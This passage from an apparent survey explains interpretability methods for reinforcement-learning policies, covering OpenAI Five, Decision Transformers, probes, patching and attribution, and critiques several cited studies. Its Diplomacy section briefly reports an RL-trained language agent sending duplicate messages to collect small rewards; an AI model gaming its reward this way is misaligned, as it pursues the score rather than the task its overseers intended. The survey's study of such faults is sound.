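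3. The recurrent layer combines the vector with its memory of earlier timesteps and outputs 4,096 numbers.
4. The action heads turn these numbers into logits for a primary action, a delay, a target unit and an offset. The program might sample "attack" and unit 57.
5. The engine receives the commands of all five heroes together.

The engine produces the next observation before the command arrives, so the effect of the attack can first appear in the observation after that.

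Now suppose a language model has written "I will move my army to" and has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

1. The network receives the latest token, "to", as a vector.
2. In each layer, attention compares this vector with stored vectors for all the earlier tokens and adds information from them.
3. The last layer outputs 100,000 logits, one for each token in the vocabulary.
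4. The program samples "Burgundy", adds it to the text and feeds it back as the next input.

Until someone else adds text, a language model's only new input is the token it has just produced. OpenAI Five also receives its previous command, but that is only about 2% of its input. The rest depends on the game, including what the five opponents have done since then.

At each step, the language model outputs one choice from a large vocabulary, while the program samples four choices for each of the five heroes. It samples all 20 before feeding any of them back as input.

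### Memory, order and training signal

The vectors stored in the second step of the language model's trace form a cache that grows with every token. After 20,000 tokens, each layer can still read a separate entry for the first token. OpenAI Five's recurrent layer stays the same size throughout a game, so new information has to replace old information.

OpenAI Five needs less memory than this suggests, because each observation describes everything the team can see. The observation also includes each unit's health over the last 16 timesteps and the last available data on enemy heroes that have disappeared from view. Training adjusted the recurrent memory in windows of 16 timesteps, or about two seconds of play, so the network had to learn to remember anything for longer without a direct training signal across the whole interval.

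Word order affects the meaning of text, so "France attacks England" and "England attacks France" mean different things even though they contain the same words. The units in a game have no such order. OpenAI Five treats them as an unordered set, so swapping two units in the list doesn't change the combined vector. A researcher who wants to follow one enemy through a game has to track the enemy itself, because its position in the list can change.

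During pretraining, a language model learns from text that supplies the correct answer at every position. If the text continues with "Picardy", the update makes "Picardy" more probable, whatever the model would have sampled. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, was not given the correct command for a hero such as Sniper. It sampled a command and later received rewards, such as 5 for winning the game or −1 when the hero died. Late in training, each hero received the team's average reward, so OpenAI Five also faced the credit assignment problem of working out which hero's actions had led to the reward.

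### Agents in order and timesteps in order

In the literature on transformers for reinforcement learning, "autoregressive" can refer to two different sequences. The sequence can run through the agents within a single timestep, as in the Multi-Agent Transformer, or through the timesteps of a game, as in the Decision Transformer (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), a single-agent design.

The game fixes the order of timesteps, so swapping two of them would produce a record of something that did not happen. The order of agents, however, is a design choice. Wen and colleagues allow any order, while Takayama and Fujita's network learns its own.

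| System | What the network outputs next | Does the environment change in between? | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model writing text | The next token | No | The actual next token |
| OpenAI Five | All heroes' commands for the next timestep | Yes | Reward |
| Multi-Agent Transformer | The next agent's action in the same timestep | Only after the last agent | Reward |
| Decision Transformer | The action for the next timestep | Yes | Recorded actions |
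| Language model trained to play a game | The next token of a message or command | Only after a complete command | Reward, after pretraining on text |

This distinction affects how to interpret attention. If the third position attends strongly to the first, the Multi-Agent Transformer's decoder is using a teammate's choice from the same moment, while a Decision Transformer is using information from the past. Sable combines both sequences in one memory matrix, which the program resets only when an episode ends, as Formanek explains. An entry in that matrix could therefore come from a teammate a moment ago or from an event much earlier in the game.

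### Decision Transformers

Chen and colleagues turn a recorded game into a sequence with three tokens per timestep: the *return-to-go*, the state and the action. The return-to-go $\hat{R}_t$ is the undiscounted sum of rewards from timestep $t$ onward, so the sequence is $\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \dots$ The network learns to predict each recorded action from the tokens before it. All three tokens of a timestep share one time embedding, whereas a language model gives each token its own position. They also trained the network to predict states and returns, but this did not improve its performance.

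To have the network play, a user sets a target return, such as 10. The network outputs an action, and the environment supplies a reward and a new state. If the reward is 3, the program lowers the target to 7 and continues. Reward is therefore an input to the network, which is trained by imitation.

Chen and colleagues report that the Decision Transformer scored an average of 74.7 on robot-movement datasets, compared with 63.9 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), a standard method for learning from recorded data. Results on four Atari games were mixed. In Qbert, the Decision Transformer scored 15.4 and CQL scored 104.2.

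The advantage may have little to do with modelling sequences. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested a much simpler method on versions of the robot-movement data where the whole reward comes at the end. They kept the best 10% of recordings and trained a small network without attention to imitate them. It averaged 78.2, while the Decision Transformer averaged 75.4 and CQL 40.8. The simple network won on seven of nine datasets, with about half the parameters and a third of the training time. The 2.8-point gap is small compared with the variation between runs, but the result suggests that the Decision Transformer beat CQL here mainly by separating good recordings from bad ones. In two further tasks with a robot arm, the Decision Transformer's input covered only the current timestep, so it had no sequence to use.

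Omori and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that Decision Transformers do badly when chance strongly affects the outcome. Suppose a safe action always earns 5, while a gamble earns 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Every recording with a return of 10 contains the gamble, so a network given a target of 10 will choose the gamble, even though it earns only 1 on average.

The states in these robot tasks contain nearly everything relevant to the next action, so the results are weak evidence about games with hidden information, where a record of earlier timesteps is more useful.

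### Studying a network that writes nothing

Most of the policies in the earlier sections output only commands, and Berner and colleagues point out how hard it is to infer intentions from these. A hero hitting a tower may be carrying out a plan to destroy it or simply doing as much damage as possible in the next few seconds. A language model can write down its reasoning before it acts. Researchers can then test whether that text reflects how the network reached its decision, which it may not.

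If a hero takes 20 seconds to cross the map and defend a tower, the network has to choose a suitable move at each of 150 timesteps. The recurrent layer may store the destination throughout, or the network may work it out again each time because every observation shows the tower under attack. The previous command is also part of the input and may help keep the hero on course. In each case, the hero's behavior would look planned. Clearing the recurrent memory halfway would help distinguish these explanations. If the hero keeps going, the current observation was probably enough. A language model can also write the plan into its text and read it back later.

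Language models also allow a shortcut called the *logit lens*. Their layers pass along vectors of the same width, so a researcher can apply the final vocabulary layer directly to a vector from a middle layer. This produces a ranking of words that often roughly indicates what the network is about to output.

OpenAI Five has no stack of equal layers between its input and its heads, and its action heads take the output of the recurrent layer. The µRTS transformer suits this method better because all five of its layers produce embeddings of the width that its action head takes. A researcher could apply the head after the second layer, mask the illegal options and check whether "attack" already has the highest logit. But the head has only 78 options, such as "move" and "north", and none for "ambush" or "wait for reinforcements". Even if the network represents such ideas, researchers cannot identify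 them with this method. They have to choose the concepts themselves and train probes for them, or trace the parts of the network that caused an action. The next two sections cover these approaches.

### Language-model agents in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command European powers and negotiate. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model, Qwen3-235B, trained to play it by reinforcement learning. The model acts by writing messages and calling software tools, for example to list legal moves, keep a diary or submit the orders for all its units.

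The orders are a joint action written as text. Because the model writes token by token, the order for one unit can depend on those it has already written, as in an autoregressive joint policy. The model has no action mask, but an incorrectly formed tool call carries a penalty of 0.1 points. A game produces about 50,000 tokens of text. Training runs 16 games under identical conditions and compares each game's return with the group's average. If the average is 3 and one game's return is 5, everything the agent wrote in that game gets an advantage of +2.

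Yan and colleagues searched the transcripts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that converts an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer vector

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{ReLU}(W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ to zero while keeping enough information to reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$. Each entry is a *feature*, and many features respond to a recognisable concept. The autoencoder they used has about 262,000.

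The autoencoder was built for Gemma rather than Qwen. Gemma, a language model with 27 billion parameters, processed the finished transcripts. Yan and colleagues looked for features that became more or less active in the agent's text as training progressed. They then used a language model to describe these features and group similar ones.

The trends they found included agents adopting the persona of Napoleon, dividing the map into spheres of influence and switching languages in mid-conversation. To test such descriptions, they showed language models one excerpt from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. They report that 26 of 29 grouped features significantly improved the answers, compared with 9 of 20 single features and 3 of 14 trends that a language model had found by summarising the games. But the single features and summary trends they list as examples all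 have p-values above 0.05, which is hard to reconcile with those counts.

The descriptions helped people less consistently. In a study with 32 volunteers, the description about spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, while the one about foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, partly because some excerpts contained no foreign language.

Yan and colleagues also put ten of the behaviours into the instructions of an untrained agent, whose average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a clearly significant difference over ten games per condition, with a t-value of 2.91. The averages and spreads they report would give that value with 20 games per condition, but with ten they give about 2.06, just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

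The method was more convincing at finding specific faults. One of two training runs failed to improve, and a feature for correctly ending a phase of the game separated the runs at the sixth training step, three steps before their rewards diverged. Counting calls to the tool that ends a phase might have worked as well, once someone knew to look for it. In the successful run, the agent sent duplicate messages for 0.02 points each and also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing.

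All of this describes the agent's text, and Gemma's features cannot show whether Qwen represented Napoleon internally or why it repeated its diary entries. The study was possible without access to Qwen's activations because both models work with language and an autoencoder for Gemma already existed. To study OpenAI Five in a similar way, researchers would first need a model that had learned to represent Dota 2 games. They could instead train a sparse autoencoder on OpenAI Five's own recurrent layer, which would bring them closer to its computation. But the resulting features would have no accompanying text, so researchers would have to work out what each one means from the game situations in which it is active.

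## Tracing an action to the parts of the network that caused it

Suppose a unit attacks when it could have retreated. If its action head is a single linear layer, the logit of option $k$ is $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, where $h$ is the trunk's output. In a typical transformer, each component adds its output to a running vector, the *residual stream*, so $h$ is a sum $c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_M$ with one vector per component. The difference between two logits is then also a sum:

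$$z_{\text{attack}} - z_{\text{retreat}} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} (w_{\text{attack}} - w_{\text{retreat}}) \cdot c_m + (b_{\text{attack}} - b_{\text{retreat}})$$

Splitting the difference in this way is called *logit attribution*. Suppose the two constants are equal, an attention layer contributes +1.2, the feed-forward layer after it −0.5, and the unit's own input embedding +0.1. These add up to a difference of 0.8. Under a softmax, the ratio of two probabilities is $e$ to the power of their logit difference, so the odds of attacking rather than retreating are $e^{0.8}$, about 2.2 to 1. Without the attention layer's +1.2, the difference would be −0.4 and retreating would be more likely, at about 1.5 to 1.

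That calculation leaves the other contributions unchanged. In the real network, the feed-forward layer takes the attention layer's output as input, so removing that output might change the feed-forward layer's contribution from −0.5 to +0.3. The unit would then still prefer to attack. Logit attribution measures only a component's *direct effect*, which does not pass through later components.

*Decision Transformer Interpretability* studies a small Decision Transformer that moves through a grid world, and splits its logits for going forward, left and right into such sums. The network has no normalisation layers, because they would make the sums inexact.

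### Normalisation, nonlinear heads and masks

Most transformers normalise the residual stream before the head, which includes dividing it by its standard deviation. Suppose the contributions above were 2.4, −1.0 and 0.2 before the network divided them by a standard deviation of 2, giving a total of 0.8. If removing the attention layer's output, which contributed the 2.4, lowers the standard deviation to 1, the total falls to −0.8, so the true direct effect is 1.6. The usual method keeps the original standard deviation, so it calculates a total of −0.4 and a direct effect of 1.2.

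Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The error averaged 49% of the true effect across the model's attention heads. They then replaced the normalisation layers with linear ones, one at a time, and briefly retrained the model after each replacement. This reduced the error to zero and made the model only slightly worse at predicting text. The error may be larger or smaller in game-playing policies.

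If the head has a hidden layer, its output may not split into a sum of one term per component. Suppose a hidden unit outputs $\max(0, x + y - 1)$, and two components supply $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. The output is 1, and removing either component reduces it to 0, so the two effects add up to 2. OpenAI Five has a linear head on a recurrent layer, so the head's output can be split into one term for each of the layer's 4,096 units. Those terms cannot be split further into contributions from the current observation and from memory, because the recurrent layer combines the two nonlinearly.

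Target selection by dot products is easier to trace. The logit difference between enemies $j$ and $k$ is $q \cdot (e_j - e_k)$, where $q$ is the query and $e_j$ and $e_k$ are the enemies' embeddings. If the embeddings stay fixed, this difference is the sum of the contributions from each part of $q$.

An action mask does not affect the difference between the logits of two legal actions. If one action is illegal, attribution still explains the difference exactly, but that difference cannot affect which action is taken. For example, the worker at the top edge of the map has a higher logit for moving north, but the mask rules out that move.

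When a team has a product policy, the log-odds between two joint actions are the sum of the units' separate logit differences. This does not hold in an autoregressive joint policy, because changing the first unit's action changes the later units' inputs and therefore all their logits.

### Saliency and relevance maps

A *saliency map* marks the parts of the input that affect the output most. Researchers find these parts by calculating the gradient of a logit with respect to each pixel, or by blurring a patch or covering an object and measuring how much the output changes. The gradient can miss an important input when the network's response has levelled off, and blurring produces images that the game would never show.

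Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers use saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the state of the game, so that the network still received a normal image. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a gap in the wall lets the ball through to the rows behind. Saliency was high around the gap, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at it. But when they moved the wall sideways, the saliency became weaker after a shift to the left and stronger after a shift to the right, instead of simply moving with the gap.

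The other two tests used Amidar, a maze game with enemies. Moving the enemies had almost no effect on their saliency, although the saliency maps had seemed to show that the agent watched enemies more closely as they approached. The displayed score was also salient, so Atrey and colleagues reset it, randomised it, froze it or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts but hardly affected the score's saliency. The score evidently influenced the agent, as its saliency suggested, but the maps didn't show how.

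The Breakout test checks only whether the map is consistent. To test whether the agent aims at the gap, one would have to move the gap and record where the agent sends the ball. The experiments also cover only two games, and only networks without memory. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes would work poorly with recurrent networks, which can carry the effects of one change into the next test.

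*Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts with an output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, giving each input a share, called its relevance, in proportion to what it contributed. If inputs contributed +1.2, −0.5 and +0.1 to a score of 0.8, those are their shares. The shares become very large when contributions nearly cancel. If +1.20 and −1.19 produced 0.01, the basic rule multiplies the relevance arriving from the layer above by 120 and −119. Practical versions modify the rule to dampen this effect, but different rules divide the same score differently among the inputs.

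*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) applied relevance propagation and a gradient-based method to five single-agent policies in the platform game CoinRun. In the resulting maps, an agent with a curiosity reward appeared to focus on platform edges and collectibles, while those for a deep Q-network stayed diffuse. Pandev judged this mainly by looking at the maps, and did not move a platform to see whether the agent responded. The study's "latent space" measurements come from a separate network trained on the frames each agent saw, so they describe where the agents went rather than what their policies represented.

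### Attention weights as explanations

In a policy whose agents exchange information through attention, the attention weights can suggest which agents influenced which, but they do not establish it. *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025) interprets the weights as signs of influence in a navigation task with five agents. At one moment, an agent's weights were higher for nearby teammates, and at another for teammates that communicated often. When the agent had no connections, its weights for all the others were equal, though none of them could have influenced it.

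An attention layer computes $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, so each entity's contribution depends on its vector $v_j$ as well as its weight $\alpha_{ij}$. A teammate with a weight of 0.9 and a vector that would move the attack logit by 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a vector that would move it by 5 contributes 0.5. After several layers, a teammate's vector also contains information about other entities, so a high weight for that teammate may reflect an enemy it has seen.

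*Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025) tested attention weights as explanations on trained teams of three to five agents. In the main navigation task, each agent observes only its own position, velocity and goal, so it needs messages to avoid collisions. An explanation assigns a weight to each link between agents. Kailas and colleagues measured how much the policy's output changed when they removed the highlighted links and when they kept only those links. If an explanation is good, the output changes a lot in the first case and little in the second.

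By this measure, raw attention weights did worse than GNNExplainer, a method that searches for the most informative links. Kailas and colleagues then trained new policies with a penalty on the entropy of the attention weights, which pushes each agent to concentrate on a few teammates. In those policies, the attention weights were the best explanation.

Kailas and colleagues' theoretical argument for the penalty is weaker than their experiment. They claim that lower entropy increases the distance between the highlighted links and the rest. But with four agents, changing the weights from 0.25 each to 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 halves the entropy and leaves that distance unchanged. The penalty also produces a different policy, so it cannot be used to explain an existing one. They report little or no loss of performance. In one task with four agents, however, the success rate rose from 69% to 100% while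 the share of runs without collisions between agents fell from 58% to 32%.

*MAWAM* (2026) describes a system for robots that handle objects together. On a long delivery task, the full version succeeded in 95% of attempts, while a version without attention between agents succeeded in 39%. Both versions had the same number of parameters, the same number of demonstrations and the same training budget. This is good evidence that attention between agents helps the team perform the task, but it doesn't show what information passed between them before a particular handover.

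### Activation patching

Activation patching changes one activation inside a trained network and measures the effect on the output. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which studies robot policies that take camera images and written commands, sets out the usual procedure:

1. Run the network on a *clean* input and a *corrupted* one that differs in a chosen way, and store the activations from both runs.
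2. Run it on the corrupted input again, but replace one activation with its clean counterpart.
3. Compare the output with that of the unaltered corrupted run.

If the corrupted input gives a logit difference of −0.4, the clean one gives 0.8, and a patch in layer 3 raises the corrupted result to 0.5, the patch has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Patching each location takes another pass through the network. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from gradients, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends confirming the most promising ones with real patches. Baroni and colleagues found that removing normalisation, a possible source of error, did not significantly improve these estimates.

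*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) explains that patching results can change with the choice of inputs, the size of the patch and the measure of behaviour. If two components carry the same information, patching either one alone may have no effect. Conversely, *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025) reviews evidence that changing a single direction within an activation can alter behaviour without revealing the path the network normally uses. *Agentic Large Language Models* therefore goes too far in describing patching as a route to rigorous causal proof.

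### An influence matrix for a team

In a policy that keeps one vector per entity, such as the µRTS transformer, patching can show which entities affect which units. A test could work like this:

1. Take a game state and a copy that differs in one entity, for example an enemy with full health instead of one health point.
2. Run the policy on both and store every entity's vector after each layer.
3. Run it on the original state again, replacing only that enemy's vector after layer $\ell$ with the one from the copy.
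4. Compare every unit's action distribution before and after the patch, using the same action masks.
5. Repeat for the other entities.

With $\pi_i$ for unit $i$'s distribution and $\pi_i^{(j)}$ for its distribution after a patch to entity $j$, the entries of the *influence matrix* are

$$M_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \left| \pi_i^{(j)}(a) - \pi_i(a) \right|$$

This is the share of probability that moves from some actions to others. If the patch to the enemy changes the first unit's probabilities from 0.69 for attack and 0.31 for retreat to 0.40 and 0.60, the entry is 0.29. An invented result for two units could look like this:

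| | Patch the enemy | Patch unit 1 | Patch unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in unit 1's actions | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Change in unit 2's actions | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

Unit 2 responds to information about unit 1, but unit 1 hardly responds to information about unit 2. One pass fills a whole column, so 40 entities and five layers would take 200 passes for each state, plus the runs that supply the replacement vectors.

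The meaning of the matrix depends on which layer is patched. A patch at the input has the same effect as changing the observation. After the last layer, the head processes each unit's vector separately, so a patch to unit 1 can affect only unit 1. At layers in between, other vectors may already contain copies of the patched information. A zero entry for a late layer therefore means that the entity's vector had no further influence after that point, though the entity may have had influence through earlier layers.

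The entries also depend on the replacement value. Changing an enemy's health from 1 to 100 will usually have a larger effect than changing it from 1 to 2, so a fair comparison requires changes of similar size to each entity, with the effects averaged over many states. Flavin and Sen's head-importance measure cannot replace this test because it comes from the critic, not the policy.

### Shared representations and sampled actions

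In a product policy, information about one unit can reach another within a timestep only through shared representations, such as attention between their vectors or OpenAI Five's pooling step. If a researcher keeps the inputs fixed and forces unit 1 to choose "retreat" instead of "attack", unit 2's action probabilities should not change.

In an autoregressive joint policy, influence can also travel through sampled actions. Patching the enemy may change unit 1's action, which is then an input for unit 2. Let $p(a_1)$ be unit 1's distribution and $\pi_2(\cdot \mid a_1)$ unit 2's distribution given that action, with a prime for the patched versions. The change in unit 2's overall distribution splits into two parts:

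$$\underbrace{\sum_{a_1} p(a_1)\big[\pi_2'(\cdot \mid a_1) - \pi_2(\cdot \mid a_1)\big]}_{\text{through shared representations}} + \underbrace{\sum_{a_1} \big[p'(a_1) - p(a_1)\big]\,\pi_2'(\cdot \mid a_1)}_{\text{through sampled actions}}$$

For the first part, the researcher patches the enemy's vector but gives unit 2 the actions unit 1 would have taken without the patch. For the second, the researcher keeps the patch in place and changes those actions to the ones unit 1 takes with the patch.

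Suppose a patch at the fork lowers unit 1's probability of going left from 0.9 to 0.2. Before the patch, unit 2 goes right with probability 0.95 if unit 1 goes left and 0.05 if unit 1 goes right. The patch lowers the first of these to 0.85 and leaves the second unchanged. Unit 2's overall probability of going right falls from 0.86 to 0.21. Shared representations account for 0.09 of the drop and sampled actions for 0.56.

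The split depends on the order of the changes. If the sampled actions change first and the representations second, the parts are −0.63 and −0.02. Reporting both versions shows how much the two routes interact. Here, the two versions differ by 0.07.

The Multi-Agent Transformer is well suited to this test because its decoder can process a list of given actions in one pass, as it does in training. With many agents, there are too many action sequences to sum over exactly, so a researcher would have to sample them.

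The test has to stop after one timestep, because after that unit 1's action can influence unit 2 in any policy by changing the game. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) measures how an agent's action affects its teammates' distributions, including how certain their decisions become. It uses *Shapley values*, which average an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join the team. The method works from the policies' output distributions, so it does not locate the influence inside the networks.

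### What researchers have tried and what they propose

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for studying trained networks directly instead of restricting their design. They call interpretability work in the multi-agent field anecdotal, describe their own suggestions as speculative, and report no experiments. Their suggestions include grouping agents into teams by analysing the weights of a mixing network such as QMIX's, using causal interventions to decode messages that agents have invented, and finding the part of a shared actor-critic network that serves the actor.

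| Method | Tried on trained policies | Proposed by Poupart and colleagues for teams |
|---|---|---|
| Logit attribution and circuit analysis | Attribution in a single-agent Decision Transformer | Separating the actor from a shared network |
| Saliency and relevance propagation | Single agents in Atari games and CoinRun | Measuring each agent's contribution |
| Attention weights | Teams in navigation tasks, including tests that remove links | Finding key information in messages |
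| Activation patching | Robot policies that follow written instructions | Causal tests of communication |
| Sparse autoencoders | Single-agent policies | Grouping agents with similar roles |
| Shapley values | Teams | Cheaper substitutes, such as relevance propagation |

The sparse autoencoders in the table use the policies' own activations, unlike the one in the Diplomacy study. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies one to a robot policy whose layers produce a vector for each image patch, each word of the instruction and each part of the upcoming action. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a single agent that sorts shapes into buckets. Its autoencoder's training objective also rewards features that predict the agent's logits, which partly explains why it finds features that correspond to particular actions.

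Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that these methods can produce misleading explanations and that there is usually no known correct explanation to check them against. They also suggest steering a team by changing its activations, which the next section covers.

### Networks designed to be interpretable

The alternative is to build a network whose parts already have a meaning. Poupart and colleagues expect such designs to scale poorly to many agents and often to reduce performance. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, report better results than standard methods with a design called ELV. Each agent converts its history into a set of vectors called *concepts*, 8 to 24 of them in the tests. The network gives concept $k$ a weight $\alpha_k + \beta_k$, and a linear head computes the action values from the weighted sum:

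$$Q_i = w_Q \cdot \sum_k (\alpha_k + \beta_k)\, c_k + b_Q$$

The difference between two actions' values therefore splits into one contribution per concept, as in logit attribution. The split is exact only while the weights are fixed. The weights depend on all the concepts, so removing one concept changes the weights of the others, much as with normalisation.

ELV's comparison with QMIX doesn't isolate the benefit of concepts. The weights depend on a summary of every agent's concepts, even during play, whereas QMIX agents act on their own observations. ELV also adds a reward for exploring. On one difficult StarCraft map, it won over 90% of games with this reward but got stuck in poor strategies without it.

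The concepts have no predefined meanings, so Sun and colleagues match each observed feature, such as a particular enemy, to the concept that best reconstructs it. No two features can share a concept, which makes the concepts look distinct even if several carry similar information. In one recorded game, a concept associated with a certain enemy became more active as the units began a counter-attack. Suppressing that concept and checking whether the units still attacked would be a stronger test.

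The second set of weights, $\beta_k$, is meant to capture interactions between one agent's concepts and its teammates'. But the published formula is linear in each pair of concepts, so it splits into a term for the agent's concept and a term for the teammate's. The teammate's term is the same for every $k$ and cancels in the softmax, so teammates can affect $\beta_k$ only through the shared summary. The same problem affects the scores for how much one agent depends on another. In the example game, agent 1's dependence on agent 3 rises to 0.541, which Sun and colleagues interpret as support for a teammate chasing an enemy. But with the published formula, nothing specific to agent 1 remains in that score after the softmax, so it is a rating of agent 3 rather than a measure of agent 1's dependence on it.

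In *Interpreting multi-agent reinforcement learning decisions via key feature activation*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) connect states to actions through linear combinations that a user can inspect. They too report better performance than the original networks, and they test how sparse and faithful the explanations are.

Decision trees are easier to read than neural networks because each decision is a series of simple comparisons, such as "is the enemy within two cells?". *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) trains trees that are meant to replace neural policies and act in the environment themselves. In tests that included traffic-signal control, the method matched the best existing ones in a fraction of the running time. A tree's comparisons are the actual reasons for each light change if the tree controls the lights, but they are only a hypothesis about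 the neural network if it stays in control, because two policies can agree on nearly every action while using different information.

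## Probing hidden states for plans and for other agents' intentions

Researchers can look for a hero's plan in OpenAI Five by training a probe on the network's activations to predict what the hero will do later. They cannot tell from the hero's commands alone whether it is following a plan.

### Training a probe

To find out whether a hero's memory contains the next tower it will attack, a researcher could do the following:

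1. Freeze the policy's weights, let it play many games and store its hidden state at every timestep.
2. Label each stored state with the tower the hero went on to attack, which only the rest of the recording shows.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the hidden state.
4. Test the classifier on games that were not in its training data.

The simplest classifier is a *linear probe*. It gives each class $k$ a score $l_k = w_k \cdot g + b_k$, where $g$ is the vector of activations, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Only $w_k$ and $b_k$ change during training. Researchers usually prefer linear probes because a classifier with several layers could compute the answer from raw information about the game, even if the policy never does.

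Accuracy can be misleading when one class is much more common than the others. If a hero attacks no tower in 80% of the stored states, a probe that always predicts "none" is 80% accurate. Many studies therefore report the *F1 score*. For one class, this is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct and recall $R$ is the share of real cases that it identifies. *Macro F1* is the average of the F1 scores over all classes. With four towers and "none" as the five classes, this probe has an F1 of 0.89 for "none" and 0 for every tower, so its macro F1 is only 0.18.

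### Why decodable information may not affect the action

Suppose the trunk outputs two numbers: the logit difference between attacking and retreating, and the health of the nearest enemy. A probe can decode the health perfectly, but changing the second number would not change the odds of attacking. The network may have stored the health for another head or just passed it on from the input.

A probe can also find a poor direction for information that the policy does use. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state rise whenever the hero is about to attack, but the policy uses only the first to choose its action. The probe will probably give weight to both, so moving the activations along its direction changes the action less than an equally large change to the first number alone.

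Four controls help to narrow down what a successful probe means:

| Control | Result that weakens the claim |
|---|---|
| Probe an untrained network of the same design | The score is just as high, so training did not create the information |
| Probe the raw observations | The score is just as high, so the input already contained the information in an easily readable form |
| Test on held-out games, levels or partners | The score falls sharply, so the probe had learned details of its training data |
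| Change the activations and let the policy act | Behaviour stays the same, so the policy may not use what the probe found |

The untrained network is an important control because layers with random weights keep much of the information in their input and can make that information easier for a linear probe to read. Held-out data must consist of whole games. OpenAI Five acts about 7.5 times per second, so splitting the data by random timesteps would put nearly identical states in both the training and test sets.

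Only the last control tests whether the policy uses the information. Activation patching copies an activation from another run. With a linear probe, the researcher can also add a multiple of $w_k$ to the hidden state, which makes the probe more confident in class $k$. If the policy uses the same direction, the agent should start to behave as though $k$ were true. The researcher also needs to compare the result with the effect of random vectors of the same length, because any strong disturbance can change what an agent does.

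To see how a change affects a team, researchers have to let the game continue afterward. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies language-model agents, points out that an altered action changes the history on which later decisions depend. Measuring only one logit can therefore miss the effect on the team.

### Future objectives in OpenAI Five

In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained probes on the state of each hero's recurrent layer. The probes were small networks with hidden layers rather than linear models. Their targets included the map location a hero would reach, the enemy buildings it would help destroy, the buildings its own team would lose, and future rewards from kills.

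OpenAI Five trained on slices of 256 timesteps, or 34 seconds, so a slice often ended before the event that the probe was supposed to predict. Raiman and colleagues solved this by discounting, as one does for a value function. With $x_t = 1$ if the event happens on the next timestep and 0 otherwise, the label is

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\, x_t), \qquad \gamma = 1 - \tfrac{1}{900}$$

The label is 1 just before the event and smaller the further away the event is:

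| Time until the tower falls | Timesteps | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 225 | 0.78 |
| 60 seconds | 450 | 0.61 |
| 90 seconds | 675 | 0.47 |
| 5 minutes | 2,250 | 0.08 |

If nothing happens before the slice ends, the program replaces the unknown label with the probe's own prediction at that point. A prediction of 0.5 at the end of the slice gives a label of 0.38 at the start. This lets the probe learn about events far beyond 34 seconds, although some of its labels are based on its own predictions.

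Raiman and colleagues used 4,000 games to choose the threshold above which a prediction counts as "this will happen", then tested the probes on another 1,000 games that OpenAI Five played against itself. The probes predicted the team's own objectives best at about version 10,000 of the policy, while their predictions of the enemy's objectives kept improving until version 56,000. The researchers conclude that OpenAI Five plans its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

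They also ran the probes on the two games against the world champions. In the first, the probes predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to take them. In the second, the probes predicted an attack on another tower, but the prediction disappeared when an enemy hero came to defend the tower.

The results show that the hidden states contain enough information to forecast these events, but not that the agents plan them. A tower attack can be predicted from the heroes' positions and the towers' health, which are all in the current observation. The paper reports no probe on raw observations, and its probes have hidden layers, so they could have computed part of the forecast themselves. Probes can also predict from a hero's memory that its own team will lose towers, even though the hero does not plan that loss.

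The study also reports no interventions, such as changing a hero's memory until the probe predicts an attack on a different tower and then observing where the hero goes. Because these probes are nonlinear, no single direction in the memory represents "top tower", so a researcher would have to compute a new change for every state.

OpenAI Five's designers let the win-probability output pass a gradient with a very small weight back to the main network, but blocked the gradients from the other prediction outputs. Training therefore pushed the recurrent layer slightly toward storing information about which team would win. One of those other outputs predicted how a hero's wealth would rank within the team at the end of the game. It affected play through hand-written rules, which used the prediction to decide which heroes bought items for the whole team.

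### Why a board-shaped memory is easier to read

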